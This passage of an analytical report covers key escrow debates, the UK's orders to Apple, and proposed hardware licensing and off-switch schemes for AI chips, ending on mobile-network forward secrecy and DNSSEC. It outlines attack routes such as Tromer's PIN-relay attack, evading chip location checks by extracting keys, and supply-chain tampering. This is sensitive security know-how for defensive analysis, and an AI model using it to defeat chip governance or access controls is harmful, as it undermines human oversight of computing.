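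The critics had no measured figure for how often police would use the keys. The FBI said it was locked out of 7,775 devices in 2017, which would mean about 21 requests a day if each device led to one. In 2018, the security researcher Robert Graham expected thousands of requests a day from 100,000 agencies around the world. Both figures imply daily use, but securing a vault that opens 21 times a day is a different problem from securing one that opens every minute. The premise also depends on the two-hour deadline, which a government could relax, but the 1997 report argued that few secure systems of that size existed even with a day to respond.

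How many people a single breach exposes depends on the design of the escrow system. In one common proposal, each message carries its own session key, encrypted under the escrow agent's public key. Anyone who steals the agent's private key can then decrypt every message sent that way, including old ones, if they have the encrypted data, so the system loses forward secrecy. The 2015 paper adds that the loss grows with the period that police want to be able to search. If they can look back a year, a year of everybody's data is at risk. Where the data exists only on phones, a stolen master key still puts all users at risk, but the thief can read data only from the phones they get hold of.

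### Ray Ozzie's vault

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, used this limit in a proposal called Clear. He began showing it to experts in 2016, and Levy's article made it widely known in 2018. When an owner first sets up the phone, it creates a secret PIN, encrypts it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the encrypted PIN. Police who have the phone and a warrant read out the encrypted PIN and send it to the manufacturer. Trusted employees there enter a vault, decrypt the PIN with the private key, which stays in a hardware security module, and send it back. Once police unlock it with the PIN, the phone permanently disables itself, so they cannot return it to its owner and continue to monitor it.

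Ozzie's main argument was that manufacturers already guard very valuable keys, since a thief with the key that signs operating-system updates could endanger billions of users. He reasoned that if the public trusts Apple's vault with that key, storing a second key there adds no weakness that Apple does not already manage. The Cato Institute described this as more a rhetorical point than a new technical one, but it is a good answer to the claim that no organisation can keep a valuable key safe. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner, called the approach "completely reasonable".

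Ozzie's critics answered that access keys would be used far more often than signing keys. Bellovin, in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*, estimated a few uses a year for signing keys and many a day for access keys. A company can schedule a signature in advance and take extra precautions, but it cannot do this for a task that staff repeat all day. Bellovin called this danger "routinization". Graham made the same point in Errata Security's *No, Ray Ozzie hasn't solved crypto backdoors* (2018), arguing that a vault becomes less secure the more people use it and the more often they do.

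Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) also claimed in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* that access keys are worth more to most attackers than signing keys, because they open a targeted phone immediately. They are less persuasive on this point, because the Clear key is useless without the phone, whereas somebody with a signing key might get malicious software onto phones from a distance.

Frequent use puts a key at greater risk, but rare use alone does not protect it. Thieves got MSI's Boot Guard keys, which the company rarely used, and Microsoft's 2016 key, which it no longer used for signing. A rarely used key can have better protection if its owner makes the effort.

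Frequent use also creates a danger other than theft, because each request is a chance to trick the people in charge of the key. Eran Tromer, a cryptographer, demonstrated this during Ozzie's presentation at Columbia University in January 2018. In his attack, a criminal gets brief access to the victim's phone and copies its encrypted PIN. He puts the copy on a second phone of the same model and arranges for police to seize that one. The police obtain a warrant and the manufacturer decrypts the PIN in good faith. The rigged phone then transmits it to the criminal, who can unlock the victim's phone even though the private key never left the vault. Ozzie acknowledged the flaw and said he could fix it. Bellovin admitted that he and the other experts in an earlier group had missed it.

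Ozzie also addressed frequency. Large companies already use keys at scale, he said, and Apple vouches for thousands of software developers this way. The comparison is limited because Apple can cancel a certificate it issued by mistake but cannot take back the contents of a phone once they have been disclosed.

### The British orders to Apple, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud data worldwide. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups, photos and other files so that Apple cannot read them. According to Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025), Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users, said it had never built "a backdoor or master key", and appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears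 complaints about surveillance.

Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025) reported that the Home Office argued it needed access to fight terrorism and child abuse. After American objections, the Home Office withdrew the worldwide order, then issued another that applied only to users in Britain. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reported in August 2026 that Apple had challenged this order too. Apple says any such access weakens security for all its customers. The tribunal has since ruled that the government must admit that it gave Apple an order, and TechRadar, in *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, expects a final hearing in 2027.

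Both sides have mostly repeated the arguments of 1997 and 2015. The 2015 paper had asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements so that outsiders could look for weaknesses, but the British government refused for more than a year to confirm that the order existed. Nobody outside the case can say whether the order requires a master key, a key for each user or something else, or estimate what a thief would gain.

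Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook the backups of Apple customers who have not turned on Advanced Data Protection, which is optional. Apple must be able to read these backups, and the government says the company has helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. A company can therefore hold the keys to a very large amount of customer data for years without any publicly known theft of them, which is the kind of record Ozzie had in mind. However, a theft by an intelligence service might well have stayed secret.

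### Reading messages and permitting computation

No government has run an escrow system on the scale that critics feared, so the critics have had to argue from logic and analogy. They can show that a thief who steals a single key for all devices can open every one of them, that a two-hour deadline makes it harder to keep keys offline, and that a worked attack such as Tromer's defeats a particular version of the design. But these arguments cannot give the probability that somebody will steal a well-guarded key in a given year.

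In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018), Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues assessed Clear with a set of questions from the US National Academies and acknowledged that most of the answers were "It is impossible to determine". They thought a safe version possible, "though to us, not plausible". The agreement among critics also counts for less than the number of signatures suggests, since four of these five had signed the 2015 paper, as had everyone who signed the 1997 one. Officials have a poor forecasting record as well. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, but this did not happen.

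The critics' case applies only in part to a governance root. The 1997 report distinguished escrow agents from certification authorities, which sign statements about who owns which public key. A thief who steals an authority's signing key can forge certificates, while one who robs an escrow agent may get every user's secrets. A governance root is a signing key, so a thief could not use it to decrypt old messages, and the objection about forward secrecy does not apply. The authority holding the root would also not need to act in secret and could publish every licence it signed, whereas police cannot announce a wiretap to its target.

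The objection about frequency may still apply, depending on how often chips need a new licence and which key signs it. Delay would matter more than in escrow, where it holds up an investigation. If a licensing authority is a day late, lawful computers may stop. The authority would therefore need spare equipment and staff who could sign at short notice, and both would give thieves more ways to reach the key.

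Escrow and licensing also differ in who would report misuse. The 1997 report called the owner of a key the "first line of defense", because nobody has a stronger interest in its safety. A phone's owner is the victim when somebody misuses its escrowed key, and would complain if he knew. The owner of a chip that runs on a forged licence is probably the thief or the thief's customer, and has reason to keep quiet. Owners would complain only if the thief used the key to switch off their chips.

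## Design papers: which keys a computing-governance scheme would create

No country appears to license computation chip by chip, so the evidence about a governance root comes from proposed designs. Since 2024 researchers have published several for AI chips, the processors that companies link by the thousand to train and run AI models. They chose chips because only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy data or software. The papers are good evidence of which keys a scheme would need and how often somebody would have to use them, but they cannot show whether an authority would keep the keys safe, because nobody has built a complete system.

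### What a chip would have to do

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main functions. A chip might have to prove what it is and what it has computed, which would require an attestation key of the kind explained above.

It might also have to report where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time t that the answer took. No signal travels faster than light (c), so

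distance ≤ c × t / 2

A chip that answers a landmark's query within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that landmark. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer, and several landmarks can narrow the area to roughly one country. An owner who delays the answer only makes the chip seem further away. To cheat, the owner could extract the chip's private key and load it into another chip that stays near the landmark while the original goes elsewhere.

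A chip might run only with a current licence, which it would check using the licence provider's public key, stored in memory that nobody can change. Intel already sells a similar product, in which some processor functions stay locked until the customer buys a licence.

Finally, chips might encrypt the traffic between them, so that whoever hands out the keys decides how many can work together.

| Function | Key inside the chip | Key outside the chip | What theft of the outside key gives |
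|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity and past use | Attestation key | The key that certifies genuine chips | Passing off any machine as a genuine chip |
| Reporting location | Identity key that signs answers | The certifying key and the landmarks' own keys | Making smuggled chips appear to be where they should be |
| Running only with a licence | Public key only | Licence-signing key | Unlimited licences |
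| Accepting new rules | Public keys only | Update-signing keys | Changing what chips permit |
| Connecting only to approved chips | Traffic-encryption keys | The key that authorises connections | Larger clusters than the rules allow |

A scheme that only checks location does not need a licence-signing key, and a pure licensing scheme does not need secrets in the chips.

### Petrie's off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed licensing design. Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs a minor but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, only while it has permission.

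A block obtains permission in steps:

1. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it uses once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against its public key and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

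The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie made "stop" the default because an authority cannot reliably send an off signal to a chip that somebody has shielded and disconnected. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a licence.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To remove the lock physically, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in security, where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

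The blocks in Petrie's main design contain only a public key, hardwired into the circuit during manufacture. A thief at the factory would find no list of secret keys to copy, so the design avoids the weakness that exposed SIM cards.

However, having many blocks doesn't protect against theft of the authority's private key, because they all trust the same one. Petrie acknowledges, in a table of attacks on the system around the chip, that a thief with this key could issue unlimited valid licences and "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism". He recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key (quorum signing, whose record the next section examines), storing it in hardware security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

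The same table covers deletion. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorisation key, no one could issue another licence, and every chip that depends on the key would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie's remedy is to keep several encrypted backups in different places. This works against his remedy for theft, since each backup is one more thing to steal. An ordinary signing key needs backups less, because a company that loses it can no longer issue updates but its products keep working.

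Hardwiring has a similar drawback. Petrie prefers it to writing the key into the chip after manufacture because it leaves less room for mistakes or tampering, but nobody can replace a stolen key in a finished chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that an older generation of AI chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced work. A thief's licences could stay useful for about that long even if the maker immediately changed the key in new chips. Batch keys would limit the damage, but a hardwired key is part of the pattern printed on the chip, so each batch would need its own version.

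Petrie also sketches blocks that use shared secrets, in case a quantum computer breaks today's public-key signatures. Each block would hold a 256-bit key, and the authority would keep a copy. This brings back the per-device secret and the factory list. If a million chips each had 1,000 such blocks, the list would hold a billion keys and take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Another variant, in case all cryptography fails, gives each block 10,000 secret bits, and every licence must reveal 50 of them. The secrets for a billion such blocks would take up 1.25 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

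Petrie would mix these blocks with the main type. A thief would then need both the signing key and the list to run a chip properly. But there would be two secrets to guard instead of one, and losing either could stop the chips.

### Two billion signatures a day

To show that nonces will practically never repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day:

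1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day

This is about 23,000 licences a second. Petrie gives a five-year total of 36 trillion licences, but these inputs yield 3.65 trillion. The larger figure would be consistent with 10,000 blocks per chip, a number he uses elsewhere. The error does not affect his conclusion about nonces, since the chance of a repeat is negligible with either total.

The rate matters more for the safety of the key. Bellovin estimated that an ordinary signing key is used a few times a year. Under Petrie's assumptions, a licensing key would have to run day and night on machines that receive requests from chip owners. Computers can easily produce signatures this fast, but people cannot check them, so software would decide which requests to grant.

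Even if the key stayed in a hardware security module, an intruder who controlled the computers that send requests to the module could obtain licences. A few million extra signatures might not stand out among two billion a day. This access would end once the authority noticed and removed the intruder, so it is less serious than theft of the key.

The load depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Blocks per chip | Licensing pattern | Signatures a day, for a million chips | Signatures a second |
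|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Twice a day | 20 billion | 231,000 |
| 1,000 | Twice a day | 2 billion | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | Weekly | 143 million | 1,650 |
| 1,000 | Every 30 days | 33 million | 390 |
| Any number | Twice a day, one signature for the whole chip | 2 million | 23 |

Longer licences are the simplest way to reduce the load. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, though to leave time to restore a broken connection. But every block loses its allowance when the chip loses power, however long its licence. If a data centre with 100,000 chips restarted after a power cut, it would need 100 million new licences at once. An authority equipped for 23,000 signatures a second would take over an hour to supply them, even if it served nobody else. The authority would therefore have to keep the key available at all times, even if most licences lasted for months.

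A single signature covering all of a chip's nonces would cut the number of signatures a thousandfold, but the remaining two million a day would still be far too many for people to approve one by one. Each block would also have to confirm that its own nonce was among those signed, a check that Petrie's paper does not describe.

To protect signing keys in frequent use, many organisations keep a root key offline and use it only to approve a working key, which signs the daily traffic and expires after a few weeks. Petrie's main block could not use this arrangement safely, because it has no clock or permanent memory and so could not tell that a working key had expired. A thief who copied the working key and the root's approval of it could use them indefinitely.

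One of Petrie's variants comes closer to keeping the key offline. He proposes it because it is hard to verify that a random number generator works as claimed. The block combines its identity number with a counter instead of using a random nonce. It records the counter permanently and raises it by one with each licence. The authority would know the values in advance, so it could sign months of licences on a machine with no network connection and release them when they fell due. A thief who stole these stored licences could use each one only on the block it was made for. However, writing to the permanent memory needs a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker could cut off that supply, the counter might not advance, and an old licence might work again.

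### Approval by several governments

Petrie also worked with three colleagues on a more ambitious design, commissioned by ARIA, a British agency that funds research. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call the design flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It is meant to let rival states check each other's AI work without revealing secrets, so the four researchers assume that some attackers will be governments.

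In the flexHEG design, a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors what the chip does, signs statements about it and can block forbidden work. Both are inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements, and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Each flexHEG device therefore contains its own secret key and, as with any attestation key, there is doubt about whether copies exist elsewhere.

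The rules are software, so somebody must be able to change them. Petrie and Aarne would divide that power among n parties, such as governments, and require k of them to agree. The device computes a fingerprint of the proposed update, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, and installs the update once it has counted valid signatures from k different parties. A thief would then have to steal k keys to change the rules, and blocking all changes would require destroying n − k + 1 keys. With five parties and a threshold of three, both numbers are three.

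In flexHEG, an update can also change the list of signers, so the other parties can vote to replace a member's stolen key. Hardwired keys can't be replaced this way. But a thief with k keys could use the same function to replace the rightful signers on every device that accepted the update.

Because owners might refuse updates they dislike, Petrie and Aarne would require each device to have a periodically renewed licence stating the oldest version of the rules still allowed. A device would stop working if it went too long without a new licence or if its rules were older than that version. With three-month licences, which they give as an example, a million devices would need about 11,000 licence signatures a day, or one every eight seconds.

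The number could be even lower. The guarantee processor has a reliable clock, unlike Petrie's blocks, so one signed message with an expiry date could serve every device, and the authority would use its key four times a year. It could keep such a key offline, but it could then no longer refuse a licence to a particular owner. Frequent signatures are needed mostly to control chips individually, which is also the main reason governments would want licences to enforce export controls.

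Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting the authority's power with a baseline, a minimum set of computations that a device always permits, even without a licence. This would also limit what a saboteur could do by stealing or destroying keys, but nobody could force owners to repair a fault in the baseline. Petrie and colleagues also considered permanently restricting future updates, for example to prevent anybody from adding surveillance, and concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Until a later version can, anyone with enough update keys could add almost any function, so update keys are more powerful than keys that only sign licences.

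Anyone could inspect the guarantee processor's design, and experts would take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. This is a reasonable answer to the Crypto AG problem, in which customers could not see that the machines they bought were weak. It does not protect the signing keys, which must stay secret.

### Ansari's ranking of the threats

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and judged how close each was to working. Ansari judged that software that estimates a chip's location needs only ordinary engineering, while off-switches and flexHEG still need research. The lowest rating, "speculative", went to control by several parties who each hold a key, the protection that Petrie puts first against theft. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what happens when one signatory does not respond.

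Ansari also sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial companies that want to avoid costs or reporting would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups outside government could attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage as a chip checks a licence. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but even they could not do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore considers supply-chain compromise the more serious danger from states, because a hidden change made during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run.

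A state that can interfere with a factory does not need to steal the authority's key. It could add a second public key to the circuit and sign its own licences with the matching private key. It could also weaken the random number generator so that nonces repeated, which would make old licences valid again. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for such changes, and combining several sources of randomness. An inspector who knows the intended design ought to be able to see an extra key in the wiring, but a subtle flaw in a random number generator would be harder to find.

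Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block, because attackers can buy tools that extract secrets from a chip's power consumption, and defences against them take up space. The objection is sound for Petrie's shared-secret blocks but weak for the main design, whose block only checks signatures and has no secret to leak. Voltage attacks threaten both types.

Ansari's tiers concern attacks on chips. Theft of the authority's signing key does not fit them easily, because the thief need not touch a chip and the cost does not rise with the number of chips. It appeals to a state for the same reason as supply-chain compromise.

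### From AI chips to every device

All of these designs are for a small class of chips. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues quote. Most other chips are simple components that could not run an AI model, so even a scheme for "all computing devices" would leave most chips out. It would still cover phones, home computers and cars, whose owners have nothing to do with advanced AI.

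The number of devices would not make such a scheme impossible. If a billion devices each needed one signature a day, the authority would have to produce about 11,600 signatures a second, half the rate that Petrie's million chips would require.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its software was out of date or its licence, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator, had expired. The report recommends these mechanisms primarily for data-centre chips, but says "some limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs" might be useful if those chips came under export control. GPUs are graphics processors, which home computers use for games and which can also run AI models. In a footnote, CNAS says it would be better if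 manufacturers made the two kinds of chip more different, so that mechanisms on consumer GPUs never became necessary.

Other pressures could widen a scheme. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (a moderate size) on machines spread across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. If such methods caught up with large data centres, control of specialised chips would achieve less. Ansari also cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that governing AI computing as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

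A single root for every computing device is an extrapolation from the design by Petrie and colleagues, Petrie's off-switch and the CNAS proposal, all of which stop short of it. Petrie and colleagues argue against going that far because they expect that determined people will always be able to get some uncontrolled computing power, and they think restrictions on small-scale computing are largely futile.

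The closest earlier argument about ordinary computers was in 2002 and 2003. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed an alliance in 1999 to put a security chip, later known as the Trusted Platform Module, into personal computers. The chip held its own private key and could prove to others which software the computer had started. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to build protected areas of Windows on similar hardware. The companies called this approach "trusted computing".

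Ross Anderson, a Cambridge University security engineer who had also signed both reports against key escrow, attacked it in a widely read FAQ. He argued that it would move control of a computer from its owner to the companies that wrote the rules, which could use it to lock in customers or delete documents remotely. He also warned that whoever ran the central infrastructure would gain enormous power, and compared this to making everybody use the same bank. David Safford of IBM replied that critics had confused the chip with Microsoft's plans, and that the owner controlled the chip and could turn it off.

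Safford was right about the chip, which recorded what a computer ran but did not stop it from running anything. Anderson worried about what other companies might demand once computers could prove which software they used. Microsoft never delivered most of Palladium, but the chip remained in use, and CNAS notes that many online games now use it to keep out cheats. Players can still refuse, but then they cannot play. The owner of a computer that needed a licence to run would not have that choice, so Anderson's warning about central power applies more strongly to a governance root than to the chip he was criticising.

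### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

The US proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the act would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks and manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips.

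The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and a periodic inspection of the buyer's site could satisfy it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company declarations and location signals as the other options. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they expected. That is a fair criticism, but inspections would create no new key to steal.

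The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* has since reported that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own chip-tracking technology, which supports his account.

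The bill gained support in November during an outcry over Nvidia's compliance with export controls and its chief executive's relationship with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final package on 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

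China complained about backdoors before these events. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. In November 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun addressed a separate issue, calling the spying allegations unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing.

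Nvidia can oppose kill switches and still track its chips without contradicting itself. Tracking needs an identity key in each chip and a means of certifying it, but no licence-signing key. The reported terms of the Act do not require chips to stop working, but it requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, and a later rule could require more than location tracking.

Nvidia already has a firmware-signing key, and Ansari notes that the H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. CNAS proposed using firmware updates to add an early form of licence to exported chips, and Petrie and Aarne think such an update may be possible on existing hardware. Somebody who stole the key could sign firmware containing a kill switch, and the chips would accept it as Nvidia's, though the owner would still have to install it.

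## Protections in use: on-chip keys, forward secrecy and split keys

Petrie's countermeasures against theft of a licensing key (quorum signing, hardware security modules and batch keys) are untested on AI chips, but other industries already rely on them. Card makers, mobile networks and the operators of the internet's name system also have experience protecting per-device secrets. Their record is uneven, and several of the protections guard one key by making another more valuable.

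### Keys that the chip generates itself

A chip with a good source of random numbers can generate its own pair of keys and release only the public half. The factory reads out the public key and signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. This removes the list of secret keys that made card makers worth attacking.

The customer still has to trust that the key that signs the certificates is safe, since a thief who had it could certify any number of fake chips. The maker now has one secret to guard instead of millions and can keep it in an HSM, but its theft would do much more damage than the theft of any one chip's key. A public log of every certificate would help the maker notice any it had not issued, but the log only works if customers' software refuses certificates that are missing from it. Google's Chrome browser has required such logging for new website certificates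 since 2018.

The customer also has to trust the chip's method of choosing a key. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a flaw in a code library from the German chip maker Infineon, which generated RSA keys inside the chip. The library built each of a key's two secret primes to a pattern:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M was a fixed number, the product of many small primes, so the chip chose only k and a at random. This sped up key generation but left far too little randomness in the result. The researchers could recognise such a key from its public half and calculate the private half. They estimated that doing this for a 2,048-bit key, a common length, would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had this flaw, which was separate from the problem of keys that Gemalto's equipment had generated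 outside the chip.

Infineon's chips had passed formal security certification, and the private keys had never left them. On-chip generation therefore protects against a maker who copies keys, but not against one who makes them predictable, by accident or on purpose.

SIM cards have a further difficulty because the operator needs the same key, K, as the card. In its 2019 study of replacing these keys, 3GPP considered having the card and the operator each generate temporary key material, exchange the public parts and calculate the same new K. Someone who recorded the exchange could not calculate K. In one version, an eSIM would prove its identity with a certificate loaded in advance, so the certificate's private key would still need protecting.

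Another method loads several keys into the card at the factory but sends the operator only one. If that key leaks, the operator obtains another set from the card maker and tells the card to switch. This helps against a thief who intercepted the first delivery, but 3GPP noted that it does not help against an attacker inside the personalisation centre, which has all the keys. A follow-up draft by 3GPP (2019) nevertheless described both this method and key agreement as meeting every issue in the original study, including undetected leaks. That overstates the protection from preloaded keys, since much of the concern arose because card makers were targets.

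Operators would benefit most from replacing keys routinely. 3GPP pointed out that operators can often detect a cloned card, for example when one subscription is active in two distant places, but can rarely detect passive listening. An operator that waits for evidence of theft may therefore never act. If a replacement fails halfway, however, the card and the network hold different keys, and the customer loses every service except emergency calls and may need a new card. The 2019 study concluded that 3GPP needed no binding specifications for any of this.

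### Deliveries and audits after 2015

The SIM industry responded to the GCHQ papers mainly by tightening existing practice. Arkko and colleagues write that manufacturing and provisioning "have gained much scrutiny and have improved" since the reports. They work for Ericsson, which sells network equipment, so they are well placed to know, but they give no figures.

Encrypting key files protects them from anyone reading the emails that carry them, the method that certainly worked for GCHQ. 3GPP gives a typical batch as 10,000 to 100,000 subscriptions, so the 84,874 Somali keys GCHQ took could have come from one or a few files. Keys are also vulnerable outside delivery, as the theft of SK Telecom's subscriber records showed.

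GSMA also runs an accreditation scheme in which auditors inspect the sites where suppliers personalise cards, checking matters such as physical access, staff, key management and data handling. The scheme dates from 2000, so it was already in place when GCHQ was collecting keys. The audits could not have stopped those thefts, because the keys were leaking from correspondence outside the sites.

3GPP relied on this scheme when it judged the method that stores spare keys at the card maker. It said the keys are secure there if the personalisation centre uses an accredited key-management system built on HSMs, but may otherwise be compromised over time. The Estonian cards are a reason for caution, since audits did not reveal that Gemalto's equipment breached the contract. An audit can make careless storage less likely, but an inspector will probably also miss an intruder the company has not noticed.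 No later leak of intelligence papers has shown whether the improvements keep agencies out.

### Forward secrecy in mobile networks

Even if factories become more secure, an attacker who obtains a SIM card's long-term key can still decrypt every recorded call made with that card. Arkko and colleagues address this problem in RFC 9678, a technical standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in March 2025. They cite the reported attacks on the SIM supply chain as a reason for the standard, and argue that designers should assume some keys will leak because a powerful adversary can coerce insiders whatever the technical safeguards.

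The standard adds a temporary key exchange to EAP-AKA′, one of the procedures by which a 5G phone and its home operator authenticate each other. The exchange works as follows:

1. The phone identifies itself. The operator's database uses K to compute the usual random challenge and authentication token, together with two session keys, CK′ and IK′.
2. The operator's server picks a random secret x and calculates a public value X = x·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. It sends X to the phone with the challenge.
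3. The SIM card checks the token and gives the phone its response and session keys, as it would without the extension.
4. The phone picks its own random secret y and sends back Y = y·G with the response.
5. Each side calculates the same shared secret, S = x·Y = y·X.
6. Both derive the keys for the connection from CK′, IK′ and S together, and then delete x, y and anything else that would let them recalculate S.

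Without the extension, the connection's keys depend only on CK′ and IK′, which anyone with K and the recorded challenge can compute. The extension means an eavesdropper who has K also needs S. The recording contains X and Y, but there is no known way for an ordinary computer to work out S from them in a practical time.

A thief with K can still attack by taking part in the exchange. The code that protects X and Y against alteration depends on CK′ and IK′, not on S, so the thief can forge it. He could place equipment between the phone and the network, agree a separate secret with each side and pass the traffic along. But he must do this when the phone authenticates and stay in the path for the rest of the session, and he still can't decrypt calls he recorded earlier. To use its Somali keys this way, GCHQ would have needed to interfere with the connections of each phone it wanted to listen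 to.

The extension needs no new SIM cards, because the phone does the additional calculation, and it adds no extra round of messages. These are considerable advantages over reissuing cards, but the extension is optional. A phone that does not support it can ignore X and continue in the old way unless the operator refuses the connection, so an operator that wants to keep older phones working has to accept connections without forward secrecy.

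Two other gaps matter to an intelligence service. First, the network must protect the session keys with forward secrecy when it passes them between its own machines, or an attacker could collect them there. Second, a future quantum computer could recover S from X and Y, so an agency with K and recordings could keep both until such a computer exists. Arkko and colleagues leave quantum-resistant methods to a later update.

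There is little sign that the forward-secrecy extension to EAP-AKA′ has been deployed. Arkko and colleagues describe EAP-AKA′ as the default method within the framework their extension uses, but 5G networks can instead use 5G-AKA, a separate procedure that the extension does not cover. In *Active Attack Resilience in 5G*, Sultan, Guan and colleagues (2025) call 5G-AKA the cornerstone of authentication in current networks and confirm that it lacks forward secrecy. The latest 3GPP specification for 5G security (2026) cites basic EAP-AKA′, but its most recently added references do not include the extension, which suggests that 3GPP has not adopted it.

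Sultan and colleagues propose a replacement for 5G-AKA with a similar temporary exchange. Of the earlier designs they compare, five offer forward secrecy, but four of these do not work with existing SIM cards, and other researchers found that the fifth exposes users' locations. These problems explain some of the delay. Sultan and colleagues expect their version to work with current cards, though nobody has yet tested this in practice.

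The next chance to add forward secrecy to mobile networks is 6G, which need not work with older equipment. In February 2026, the section for subscriber authentication issues in the draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) was still a blank template. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* covers quantum-resistant cryptography, longer keys and artificial intelligence but does not mention forward secrecy, even though Ericsson employees wrote RFC 9678. Forward secrecy was once on the list of features for the second phase of 5G. Wi-Fi's current security standard, WPA3, and the latest version of TLS, which protects web traffic, already require it, but mobile networks still do not, more than eleven years after the Gemalto story.

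### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

Forward secrecy does not help the owner of a signing key, who has to prevent theft or misuse of the key itself. The attempt with the best public documentation protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses.

DNSSEC adds signatures to these translations so that a computer can reject forged ones. Its chain of trust starts with a root key, whose public half is built into the software that checks the signatures. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, has managed the root key since 2010. It keeps HSMs containing the key at two guarded sites in the United States, in Virginia and California.

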